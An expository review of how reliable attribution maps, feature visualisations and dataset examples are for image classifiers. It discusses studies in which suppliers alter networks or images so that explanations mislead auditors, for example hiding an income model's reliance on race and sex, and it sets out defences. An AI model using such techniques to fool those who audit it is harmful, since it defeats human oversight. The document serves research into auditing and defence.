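# How reliable are attribution maps, feature visualisations and dataset examples when a network may have been manipulated?

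## Three kinds of explanation, and what it means for one to be reliable

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks. An image classifier learns to tell a cat from a car through a training procedure that adjusts millions of internal numbers until its answers are mostly right. Nobody writes down the rules it follows or labels what the numbers do. To find out, researchers who work on images have long relied on three kinds of explanation. An attribution map, also called a saliency map, marks the parts of a single image that influenced the network's output. A feature visualisation is a synthetic image that activates one component of the network as strongly as possible. Dataset examples are the real images that activate that component most.

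An auditor might look at such pictures before a network goes into use, which would give a supplier with something to hide a reason to tamper with them. The pictures can also mislead without any tampering.

### A classifier and one of its units

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons, few enough that a group of researchers set out to study each one. It was trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose contest version has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes.

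A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Each layer of the network computes new numbers from those of the layer before. A neuron in a layer multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. It outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise (a step known as ReLU). This output is the neuron's activation. The convolutional layers that make up most of an image classifier apply the same weights at every position in the picture, and the resulting grid of activations is called a channel. The last layer has one neuron per class, and the activation of the "cat" neuron, before a final step that converts scores into probabilities, is the network's score for "cat".

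The word "unit" covers all of these. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) define a unit as any function that turns the network's input into a single number. This includes directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in one layer. If f(x) is a unit's activation on an image x, they consider a good explanation to be an approximation of f that a person can understand. It should describe which inputs make f(x) high and which do not.

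Researchers have applied all three kinds of explanation in unusual detail to unit 379 in an early layer called mixed3b, which they write as 3b:379. Cammarata and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Curve Detectors* that it detects curves of one orientation. It fires in only 11% of cases across the dataset.

### Attribution maps

Suppose a photograph of a clock strongly activates 3b:379. The activation is a single number, so it doesn't show which part of the photograph caused it. Attribution is an attempt to identify that part.

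Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked out a simple version for class scores. They began with an imaginary classifier whose score is a plain weighted sum of the pixel values, S(I) = w·I + b. In that case the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A real network's score is a far more tangled function of the image, but very close to one particular image I₀ a weighted sum approximates it, much as a tangent approximates a curve near a point. The weights of that sum are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels:

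w = ∂S/∂I, taken at I₀

One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives. To draw the map, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative, kept the largest across the three colour channels at each pixel, and displayed the result as an image.

A bright pixel is therefore one where a small change would greatly change the score, which doesn't mean that the pixel contributed much to the score. The two are easy to confuse when the bright pixels fall on the dog. The maps did contain information about where objects were. Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in a public contest and reached an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although their network had been trained without any information about object locations.

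The same derivative can be taken for a unit in the middle of the network, with f in place of the class score. Cammarata and colleagues used a more direct method for 3b:379. Before the ReLU step, the unit's value is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations plus a constant, so multiplying each activation by its weight gives its exact contribution. Images of these contributions showed the curves in each photograph, including some so faint that a person labelling the photographs had missed them.

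### Feature visualisations

An attribution map always concerns one image, whereas a feature visualisation is produced by a search that needs no image to start from. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced this method, called activation maximisation, in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They filled an image with random pixel values, computed the derivative of the unit's activation with respect to every pixel, and moved the pixels a small step in the direction that raised the activation. After each step they rescaled the image to the average magnitude of the training images, so that the activation could not rise merely because the pixel values did. They stopped when the activation hardly increased. A gradient attribution map displays the same derivative, but does not use it to change the image.

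Erhan and colleagues worked with small networks trained on handwritten digits and on tiny patches of natural images. They tried nine random starting points for each unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern.

In large classifiers, optimising an image only to maximise a unit's response does not produce a useful visualisation. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the result as a kind of optical illusion for networks, an image full of fine-grained noise that strongly activates the unit but means nothing to a person. Regularisation keeps the image legible by adding a penalty or constraint. Simonyan and colleagues, who also synthesised images for whole classes, maximised the class score minus a penalty on large pixel values, S(I) − λ‖I‖². Later methods penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift, rotate and rescale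 the image slightly at every step so that only robust patterns survive. Some search only among images that a separate generative model can produce. These images are the most photorealistic but also the hardest to interpret, because it may be unclear which parts came from the unit and which from the generative model.

For 3b:379, the search produced a curve every time, even when Cammarata and colleagues added a term that favours images unlike one another.

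### Dataset examples

Dataset examples take the least machinery. The researcher runs every image in a collection through the network, records the unit's activation on each, sorts the list and looks at the top 10 or 20. Erhan and colleagues considered doing this before they turned to synthesis. They saw two difficulties: how many images to keep, and how to tell what the images have in common. They also remarked that searching only the training and test sets was a needless restriction of a more general problem, which they wrote as an optimisation. In slightly simplified form it reads

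x* = argmax f(x), over all x in a set X

where "argmax" means the input at which f is largest. If X is a dataset, x* is the top dataset example. If X is the set of all images that the regulariser allows, x* is the feature visualisation. The two methods differ only in the set searched. The choice of set has a practical consequence, since a computer can check a finite list from end to end and find the true maximum, whereas in the space of all possible images it has to climb and may stop at a local peak.

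*Feature Visualization* places synthesis and dataset search on one scale, with unregularised synthesis at one end and dataset search, as the strictest regulariser, at the other. Unregularised synthesis finds patterns that never occur in reality. Dataset search avoids this by returning real photographs, but these contain much besides whatever excited the unit. Many of the images that most excite unit 3b:379, for example, are of clocks, and someone who saw only those could easily mistake it for a clock detector. Such mistakes are one reason to use synthesis. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), which applies the method to convolutional networks and vision transformers, gives another, arguing that units often respond to things that natural images do not fully represent.

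### Units that respond to several unrelated things

Unit 3b:379 is a convenient example because, unlike many units, it seems to do one thing. Unit 4e:55, in a later layer of InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call such units polysemantic in *Zoom In*. They considered whether 4e:55 might be detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share, but the visualisations were evidence against this because they showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts separately.

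They suspect this happens because it saves units. One layer of the network contains a fairly clean car detector, but the next layer spreads the car signal over several units that mainly respond to dogs. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can still distinguish them, and this leaves a unit free for other work. This is called superposition, and it is one reason researchers often examine directions instead of single neurons.

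Polysemanticity is a problem for the argmax formula because the formula returns only one maximum. A unit with three unrelated triggers has at least three peaks, and a single synthetic image may show only the highest, or the one nearest to where the search began. That image accurately shows one thing the unit responds to, but it is a mistake to read it as a full description of the unit.

### Two ways of being unreliable

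*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) gives two different definitions of an unreliable visualisation method in the same paragraph, one in words and one in symbols. In words, a method is unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualisations without changing its behaviour on the relevant test data, so the same behaviour can get different explanations. In symbols, a method is unreliable if two units u and v have the same visualisation, m(u) = m(v), but behave differently, so different behaviours can get the same explanation.

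If an explanation can change while the network's behaviour stays the same, something other than behaviour is determining the picture, and whoever controls that other factor controls what the examiner sees. If different behaviours can produce the same picture, the examiner cannot infer the behaviour from the picture, even when nobody has manipulated the network. Neither failure implies the other. For example, a method that returned a grey square for every unit would have only the second.

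A single act of tampering can produce both problems. Suppose 3b:379 is doctored so that it still fires for the same curves in every photograph, but its feature visualisation shows fur. It now behaves like the original unit despite having a different visualisation, and its visualisation matches that of a genuine fur detector even though it responds to different things. The second mismatch is the one likely to mislead an auditor, who has probably never seen the original unit.

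Read strictly, the symbolic definition rules out too many explanations. Any explanation shorter than a full table of a unit's responses will be the same for some pair of units that differ on some input, and ten top images are a very short summary. In practice, reliability depends on how much two units with matching pictures can differ on inputs that anyone cares about.

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) draws a related distinction for methods that label a unit with a concept. Faithfulness is whether the concept matches what the unit does, and stability is whether the label stays the same when the researcher uses a different set of test images. An unstable method shows the first failure even without manipulation.

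### Honest networks, altered networks and altered inputs

An examiner's options for dealing with either failure depend on who, if anyone, has interfered with the network. An honest network is one that nobody has interfered with. Its builders trained it for its task and gave no thought to how its explanations would look, so any misleading picture comes from the method or from untidiness in the network, as with 4e:55.

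A supplier may instead have altered the network's weights, and perhaps its architecture too, before handing it over. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, describe this as changing a model f to a model f′ whose outputs stay nearly the same on all the data, f′(x) ≈ f(x), while the explanations differ. This is possible because good performance on ordinary images constrains the network only on those images. A feature visualisation starts from noise and passes through images unlike any photograph, where the network's responses can change with little effect on its accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a start-up that wants to hide part of its model's behaviour from a regulator. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, point out that anyone who inspects the architecture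 can easily spot added components, but they also show that a supplier can manipulate the visualisations without adding any.

In the remaining situation, someone has altered the image but not the network. The alteration is too small to see and the prediction stays the same, yet the attribution map changes drastically. This can happen because a network's derivatives may differ sharply between two nearly identical images even when its score hardly differs. Such alterations mainly threaten attribution maps, since a feature visualisation takes no image as input, though whoever assembles the dataset has some influence over the dataset examples. One way to detect the manipulation is to compute the map by several methods. In a case that Baniecki and Biecek reproduce, an altered image fooled the method it targeted, but the average of three other methods was much less affected.

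### Exploring and confirming

How much unreliability a user can tolerate depends on whether the use is exploratory or confirmatory. Exploratory use means looking at explanations to form hypotheses about a network. Confirmatory use means relying on explanations to test a hypothesis stated beforehand or to certify a network. Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation only for exploratory use.

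In the work on 3b:379, the visualisations and the top photographs suggested that the unit detects curves. Cammarata and colleagues then tested this by drawing curves of varying orientation and radius and measuring the response. Drawings that matched the unit's feature visualisation in orientation and curvature produced the strongest activations, up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Drawings of sharp angles excited the curve detectors less the further they were from a smooth arc. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) turns this into a general procedure for units labelled with a concept, which constructs new inputs from the hypothesised concept and checks whether the unit responds as predicted.

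## Three views of how far these explanations can be trusted

Researchers disagree about how far these explanations can be trusted. Chris Olah and several co-authors, who did much to develop feature visualisation, think that the pictures show what a unit responds to and can be combined with other tools to understand the network. Geirhos and colleagues think that a picture is no evidence about a unit's behaviour if someone can change the picture without changing that behaviour. Bareeva and colleagues treat the pictures as a source of hypotheses, and think that real images and independent tests can catch the errors.

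### Pictures as building blocks

The argument for synthetic images is that they can show which features excite a unit. Clocks often excite unit 3b:379, for example, but a photograph of a clock cannot show whether the curves or the numerals mattered. Activation maximisation adds only what raises the activation, so numerals should appear only if they raise it themselves. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert conclude that optimisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes".

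*A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* reports that the responses of unit 372 correlate best with those of a cat detector, but that the unit appears to detect left-pointing whiskers. Cats and whiskers appear together in photographs, so correlation cannot easily show which one the unit detects.

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) report in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that they checked what GoogLeNet's units mean by searching for images without a generative model, so that whatever appeared in an image was causally linked to the unit's firing.

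Olah and his co-authors never recommended relying on a single synthetic image. In one of their examples, a plain search for unit 143 in the layer mixed4a produced an image with eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. They then added the term that favours images unlike one another. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had edges that curved upward, so they revised the hypothesis to fur texture. The dataset examples broadly fit this hypothesis, and included a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to excite the unit. Photographs also let a researcher see what excites the unit moderately or weakly, whereas a search usually returns only an extreme.

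In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues call the combination of feature visualisation and dataset examples "already quite a strong argument". The synthetic image establishes that something causes the unit to fire. The photographs show how the unit behaves in practice and whether it also reacts to something else. For the curve detectors they added the test with drawn curves and four more arguments:

- When someone rotates a photograph that excites one curve detector, that detector gradually falls silent and the one for the next orientation takes over.
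- The weights leading into the units spell out a recognisable procedure for detecting curves.
- Later units that use the curve detectors are ones that ought to need curves, such as detectors of circles and spirals.
- Weights set by hand according to this understanding largely reproduce the behaviour of the original units.

They concede that this evidence does not rule out a rare second trigger, but think it meets the standard of evidence in neuroscience. The later paper *Curve Detectors* states which experiment supports which claim. Feature visualisation and attribution support the claim that curves cause the units to fire. Separate experiments test whether the units respond to all kinds of curves and whether they respond only to curves.

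*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* combines feature visualisation with attribution. It replaces each unit's index number with the unit's feature visualisation, in what it calls a semantic dictionary. Given a photograph of a labrador, an analyst can then see that the network detected floppy ears at a certain place, instead of seeing only an activation for a numbered channel. Attribution estimates how much the floppy-ear detector contributed to the answer "labrador retriever" by multiplying the unit's activation by the rate at which the class score rises with that activation. An ordinary attribution map marks pixels, which mean little individually, but the same calculation applied to units inside the network can show which detected features mattered.

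The authors devote a section to whether anyone should trust such displays. They acknowledge evidence that many attribution methods are unreliable, but consider attribution between neighbouring layers well founded because the relation between those layers is nearly linear. They had also found many units without a clean meaning, but they think it can be useful to treat a unit as a detector even if it is an imperfect one.

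Researchers still assume that the input that activates a unit most strongly reveals what the unit represents. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, from 2025, adopts this premise from Erhan and colleagues almost unchanged. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert themselves wrote that feature visualisation alone "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and saw it as one building block among several.

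### From the laboratory to testing and auditing

If the pictures show what a network has learned, they might also expose faults that ordinary tests miss. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe a programming error that swaps the colour channels of every image before it reaches the network. The network still learns to classify the swapped images, so its accuracy gives little sign of the error, and attribution maps may not reveal it either. When the researchers trained a network this way, its feature visualisations came out in the wrong colours.

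They also describe a fault in a working network that writes captions for photographs. They searched for images that would make it produce the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches and trees without any birds. This suggested that the network inferred the bird from the branch. To check, they erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network still reported one. A similar search on a network that recognises activities in videos produced unconnected frames, as if the order of events did not matter. Shuffling the frames of real videos made little difference to its answers. In both cases the researchers got the idea from synthetic images and confirmed it with real photographs or videos.

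Nguyen and colleagues also suggested that it "might be a fruitful direction" to build activation maximisation into the testbeds for AI applications. Brundage and colleagues (2020), writing about auditing more generally in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, expected interpretability to become, in the longer term, a key component of audits wherever AI could harm people's rights or welfare. They also expected some uses of AI to depend on giving auditors an adequate intuition for how the model behaves. Both texts are more tentative than later citations suggest. Geirhos and colleagues cite Brundage and colleagues as proposing to audit models with feature visualisations, and Nguyen and colleagues as saying that testbeds should include them. But *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, in its discussion of interpretability, mentions feature visualisation only as one example in a long list of methods.

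Brundage and colleagues also said that, for such use, an explanation has to give its user enough insight and accurately reflect what the model does. They thought accuracy was hard to check, because anyone who could already predict the model's behaviour in all circumstances would not need an explanation. They warned that interpretability without enough rigour could produce "unjustified trust". *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* similarly warns that if developers train a model until its explanations look right, the model may just learn to produce that appearance.

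### Why a changeable picture cannot support an audit

A supplier who can make any unit produce any image can make a harmful unit look the same as a harmless one, so an auditor learns nothing from a harmless image. This is a problem even though most suppliers are honest, because the purpose of an audit is to catch dishonest ones.

Geirhos and colleagues showed that a supplier can do this. They altered InceptionV1 so that visualisations of its last layer showed images they had chosen, including the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed. They say they don't know whether anyone will seriously attempt such a fraud, but they point to a motive others had already described. Developers who find that their model relies on a protected attribute such as gender may prefer to hide the bias, because removing it would make the model less accurate.

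Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation is not a reliable tool for an auditor who did not train the network. A team that examines a network it trained itself has much less reason to fear a planted visualisation, but Geirhos and colleagues think such a team still has cause for doubt. They reason that a visualisation can explain how a network handles photographs only if the network processes synthetic images in much the same way, which nothing guarantees even in an ordinary network. They found that an unaltered InceptionV1 mostly processed the two differently.

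They also argue that a picture helps someone understand a unit only if that person can then predict, at least roughly, how the unit will respond to a new image. They proved that the inputs that activate a unit most and least cannot guarantee even a rough prediction when nothing else is known about the neural network.

Better pictures would not remove the difficulty, because the theorem applies however skilfully someone reads them. Geirhos and colleagues therefore see two options, which are to replace activation maximisation with something radically different or to build networks whose units can only be functions of a simple, known kind. A straight-line function of a single variable is the extreme case, because its highest and lowest points determine everything in between. Real networks could not be that simple, but the researchers suggest that making units more linear may help. Brundage and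 colleagues had likewise recommended research on models that are interpretable by default.

Geirhos and colleagues consider feature visualisation a useful tool for analysing what a network represents internally, and do not want researchers to give it up. They recommend using it for exploration, always together with other methods such as dataset examples. They add that even this combination may fail, because researchers have manipulated dataset examples too.

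### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

Bareeva and colleagues, whose manipulation adds no parts to the network, draw a narrower conclusion about auditors who rely on feature visualisation alone. They imagine an auditor who splits the network's internal activity into units, interprets each unit by its synthetic image, and uses attribution to see which units produced a given answer. A false image at the second step spoils the result even if the other two steps are sound. In their example, a weapon detector classifies assault rifles as harmless, and the synthetic image for the unit that recognises the rifles shows a penguin.

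Bareeva and colleagues propose looking at the photographs that excite the unit most. A supplier who wants the network to go on working has to preserve the unit's responses to real images, which also keeps the top photographs the same. A rifle unit that still recognises rifles will therefore still have rifles at the top of its ranking. If the top photographs do change, the unit has probably lost its old function, leaving the supplier with no working rifle unit to hide. They acknowledge that the check needs labelled test images and may work less well on images unlike those the network was trained for.

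The wider case for this position predates their attack. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too much on intuition, and that this had already caused illusory progress in some cases. Their two case studies were attribution maps and the study of single neurons. In a passage that Geirhos and colleagues quote, they wrote that a vivid picture of the input that most activates a neuron can lead viewers to assume that the picture represents the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron is responsible for a clearly bounded part of the task, and that the neuron's behaviour represents that of the whole network. Each of these assumptions could be false while the others are true. Leavitt and Morcos urged researchers to use their intuitions as a starting point for clear hypotheses that a test could refute.

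*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies this demand to debugging. To claim that an internal component causes a fault, a researcher would need to identify a component that stays the same from case to case, predict what intervening on it will do, and set a criterion for success or failure. On this account, research that intervenes on a network's internal mechanisms comes closer to the standard than work that only builds intuition, but it too has structural limits.

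These views overlap in many places. Geirhos and colleagues recommend exploratory use for the same reason that Leavitt and Morcos want testable hypotheses. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues also appeal to falsifiability, arguing that someone who understands a small group of connected units should be able to predict the effect of editing the weights between them. Geirhos and colleagues differ from Bareeva and colleagues mainly over what to do about a suspect picture. Bareeva and colleagues would have the auditor gather more evidence about the same network, but Geirhos and colleagues doubt that such evidence can ever be enough if the network's structure places no limits on what its units might do.

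### Where the views part

Few researchers defend attribution maps without conditions. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* defends attribution between neighbouring layers much more firmly than attribution back to the pixels, and Leavitt and Morcos treat the maps as a cautionary example. Researchers have not settled how far a map depends on what the network has learned, or how easily someone can change the map by altering the image or the network.

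For units, trust in these explanations depends largely on how well the input that activates a unit most strongly predicts its response to other inputs. Olah and his co-authors expect that input to be a good guide to what the unit detects, and can cite the curve detectors as evidence. Geirhos and colleagues reply that units with the same strongest input could respond very differently to other inputs. They are asking for a guarantee that covers every unit a network could contain, while Olah and his co-authors are generalising from units they found in trained networks, so both could be right.

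The side effects of a manipulation also matter. A supplier who can change a feature visualisation only by adding odd components or giving up a good deal of accuracy runs a real risk of discovery. If neither is necessary, an auditor has to look elsewhere for signs of tampering.

Bareeva and colleagues advise researchers to consult dataset examples, which record how the unit responds to real images. But the top-ranked images show only a small part of those responses, and a supplier may be able to influence which images rank highest. These limits affect all three views, because Olah and colleagues and Geirhos and colleagues give the same advice.

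It is harder to say whether synthetic and real images correct each other's errors. *Zoom In* treats them as complementary, because synthetic images show what causes a neuron to fire and real images show how the network uses it in practice. Bareeva and colleagues propose a defence that requires only that the real images remain reliable when the synthetic one has been falsified. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that a determined supplier could falsify both.

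Most networks do not come from such a supplier, and the behaviour of unaltered networks matters more for everyday research. Researchers disagree about whether these networks process synthetic images as they process photographs, and whether these images help people predict what a unit will do. The choice of network may affect the answer. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they used GoogLeNet because its units seemed unusually meaningful, though they did not yet know why.

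All of them accept that the pictures can suggest hypotheses, but they have not agreed on how to confirm one. For Olah and colleagues, a feature visualisation can be part of the proof because it shows something that causes the unit to activate. Leavitt and Morcos would ask what result could have refuted the hypothesis. If a viewer decides what an image means only after seeing it, the image may not rule anything out.

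## Attribution maps: how they mislead and how they can be manipulated

An attribution map for a photograph of a dog usually marks the dog, but this is weak evidence that the network recognised the animal, because a method that ignored the network could mark the dog too. An edge detector, for example, marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared an edge detector's output with maps from several popular attribution methods and found that they looked strikingly similar. In a photograph of a single object, most of the strong edges belong to the object, so viewers who already know what the photograph shows are prone to mistake a drawing of those edges for a sensible reason for the network's answer.

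An attribution map can rarely be compared with a correct one, because nobody knows in advance which pixels a network uses. Adebayo and colleagues instead checked whether the map changes when the network does.

### Two randomisation tests

In the first test they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first, and recomputed the map for the same photograph at each stage. The network gradually loses what it learned, so a map of what it learned should change. They randomised one of their networks, Inception v3 (a successor to InceptionV1), in 17 stages.

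| Method | What the map displays | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The derivative of the class score at each pixel | The map changes |
| Gradient × input | That derivative times the pixel's own value | The map looks similar, but its signs change |
| Integrated Gradients | Derivatives summed on the way from a baseline image (often black) to the photograph, times the difference between the two | The map looks similar, but its signs change |
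| Guided Backpropagation | The derivative, with negative values set to zero at every ReLU on the way back | The map hardly changes |
| Grad-CAM | The channels of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their effect on the class score | The map changes |
| Guided Grad-CAM | The Grad-CAM map times the Guided Backpropagation map | The map hardly changes |

Maps from the two methods in the middle of this range are easy to misjudge by eye. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation. The rank correlation between the old and new maps also stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored plus and minus signs, but with the signs included, it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Both methods multiply the derivatives by something close to the image itself, so the image stays visible even when the derivatives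 are random. The effect is strongest on a black background, because black pixels have the value zero and stay at zero when multiplied.

Edges can also appear without such multiplication. In a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs let their input through. That pattern is constant across a uniform patch but changes at an edge, so edges stand out even if the weights are random.

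For the second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained the same architecture until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. Such a network has memorised its answers and can only guess on new images. Its gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed clearly from those of a properly trained network. So did the maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of a handwritten digit, and someone who saw only that map could have mistaken it for a sound explanation. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods that fail these tests cannot help people debug a network or find out how it has learned to relate images to labels.

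### Criticism of the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, agree that a map should depend on the network but doubt that the weight test measures this. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to mark. A random network may mark it for that reason, while a trained network may mark it because it determines the answer. The two maps can therefore look alike even if the method has no fault.

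They therefore designed tasks in which the right map would differ from the obvious one. One network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. Another had to recognise a shape added to the picture of a digit. A third was given pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, in which only one photograph determined the label. On the tasks with several objects, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation marked the relevant object, and on all the tasks their maps differed from those of a random network. Guided Backpropagation thus passed a test it had failed on ordinary images. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the test, when done properly, is too easy to help choose between methods.

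A different kind of test gave a conflicting ranking. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, covered parts of a photograph with a blurred copy, starting with the parts that the map rated most important, and recorded how the network's output score changed. If the map identifies the important parts correctly, the score should fall quickly. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did substantially better than the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. LRP passes the score back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer.

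Binder and colleagues give two reasons for the conflict. The usual measure of similarity between maps depends on their covariance, which is about zero for two unrelated patterns of noise. A method that returned pure noise would therefore score extremely well on the weight test, and gradient maps are known to resemble noise.

The other reason is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the output cannot depend on it, whatever the weights above them, so a faithful map should leave the lake unmarked both before and after randomisation. ResNet-34 has "skip connections" that copy activations past some layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised one of those layers, the class scores remained correlated with the original scores, so a good map of that network should also stay similar.

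These objections weaken the case against Guided Backpropagation but do not show that its maps are right, because a partly blurred photograph is itself an unusual input. Failing the weight test is a reason to look for the cause, but even a map of pure noise can pass. Researchers still use the test, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a newer kind of image classifier.

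### Small changes to the image

A map that depends on the network can still be too sensitive to small changes in the image. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for changes too small to see that would alter the map without altering the predicted label. They tested 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The labels stayed the same and the network's confidence barely changed, but the maps changed greatly. In one photograph, which the network still classified as a trailer truck, the most important region moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

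Even random noise of the same size changed the map's details, though not its overall shape. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. This matters even when nobody is manipulating the image, because cameras and scanners also add noise. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate, but it could still be manipulated.

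A gradient map correctly measures how the network's score responds to tiny changes in a particular image, both before and after the alteration, so Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that the methods are broken. The network is the fragile part. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) make the related criticism that researchers' measures of robustness largely ignore how much the network's outputs differ between the two inputs. A poor robustness score may therefore reflect a weakness of the network instead of the method, and they propose a new definition of similar inputs to separate the two. This distinction is useful to someone designing a method, but less reassuring to a doctor who uses the map to choose where to take a biopsy and gets different maps for two scans that look identical.

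### Why a gradient can turn sharply

An image with two pixels is enough to show how a score can stay level while its gradient turns. Call the pixel values x₁ and x₂, both positive, and let the score be

S(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

which is simply the larger of the two values. At the point (1.00, 0.99) the score is 1.00. Raising the first pixel a little would raise it and changing the second would do nothing, so the gradient is (1, 0) and the map puts all the importance on pixel 1. At (0.99, 1.00) the score is still 1.00, but the gradient is (0, 1) and all the importance falls on pixel 2. Neither pixel has changed by more than 0.01.

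The points with a score of 1 form a line with a right-angled corner at (1, 1). The gradient is perpendicular to lines of equal score, so its direction changes by 90 degrees at the corner.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, give this account for real networks, where the line becomes a curved surface in a space with one dimension for every pixel value. They first showed how much control an attacker can have. With changes to a photograph that were hardly visible, they could make its map match a picture of their choice, such as the map of a different photograph. This worked for all six methods they tried, on 100 images each, without changing a single classification. They then proved that between two images p and p₀ with the same score, the direction of the gradient changes by at most

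|λ| × d(p, p₀)

where λ is the strongest curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood and d is the distance between the images along the surface. If the surface folds back on itself, two images can be close together in pixel values and still far apart along it, which also allows their maps to differ.

The corners come from the ReLU steps. Dombrowski and colleagues round them off by replacing ReLU(z) with a smooth function called softplus, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)). They show that the curvature is then at most proportional to β. In the two-pixel example, the curvature in the middle of the bend is β/√2. With β = 1, the gradients at the two points become (0.5025, 0.4975) and (0.4975, 0.5025), too close for a viewer to tell apart.

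The smoothed network is used only to produce the map, and the original network still makes the prediction. On manipulated photographs, this recovered the original maps. Attackers who know about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but with much less success. SmoothGrad protects about as well, and Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the two methods are nearly equivalent for a one-layer network. SmoothGrad is slower because it typically needs 10 to 50 noisy copies of the input, while softplus needs one pass.

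Smoothing makes the map steadier but less accurate, because the map then describes a blurred version of the network. At the point (3, 1) in the example, a small change to pixel 2 has no effect on the score, and the true gradient is (1, 0). The smoothed gradient with β = 1 is (0.88, 0.12), which gives pixel 2 some importance that it does not have locally.

### Altered networks that keep their accuracy

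Someone who alters a network can change its attribution maps for all images at once, including images nobody has seen yet, whereas altering an image changes only that image's map. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) demonstrated this on three ImageNet classifiers in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*. VGG19's accuracy fell from 72.4% to between 70.4% and 72.1%. Across the three networks, accuracy usually fell by around two percentage points.

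In some of the altered networks, the maps marked the border of the picture, whatever the picture showed. In others, when a picture contained both an elephant and a fire engine, the map for "African elephant" marked the fire engine and vice versa. With LRP maps, this swap worked on about 95% of test pictures for VGG19 but almost never for DenseNet121, a different architecture. An alteration aimed at one attribution method often changed the maps of other methods too.

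This is possible because accuracy depends on which side of a decision boundary each image falls, while a gradient map depends on the slope of the score at that image. Many boundaries separate the same images equally well but have quite different slopes. Heo and colleagues fooled Grad-CAM, among other methods, even though it passes the weight test. Passing means only that the map depends on the weights, which a supplier controls.

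One of their networks predicted people's incomes. It relied on race and sex, and its attribution map showed this. After the alteration, the network was essentially as accurate as before, but its map no longer showed either feature as important.

The false maps could be detected by a test on the image's pixels. Heo and colleagues disturbed the pixels of each image in the order of importance given by a map and measured how fast the prediction got worse. With the order from the original map, the prediction got worse as fast in an altered network as in the original, so the altered network was still using much the same parts of the image. With the order from the altered map, it got worse more slowly than with a random order. An examiner can compare a map's order with a random one without having the original network. Adding noise to the weights did not expose the alteration. SmoothGrad maps were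 harder to falsify, and doing so convincingly lowered top-5 accuracy (the share of images for which the right class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes) by around ten percentage points.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves that for any classifier there is another that gives the same output on all the data but has nearly any chosen gradient map. The proof assumes that real images lie on a d-dimensional surface inside the D-dimensional space of all possible images, where d is much smaller than D. The data determine the classifier's score on this surface, and therefore the score's slope along it, but not the slope in directions that lead off it. After rescaling, the average squared difference between the new classifier's map and the chosen one is at most d/D.

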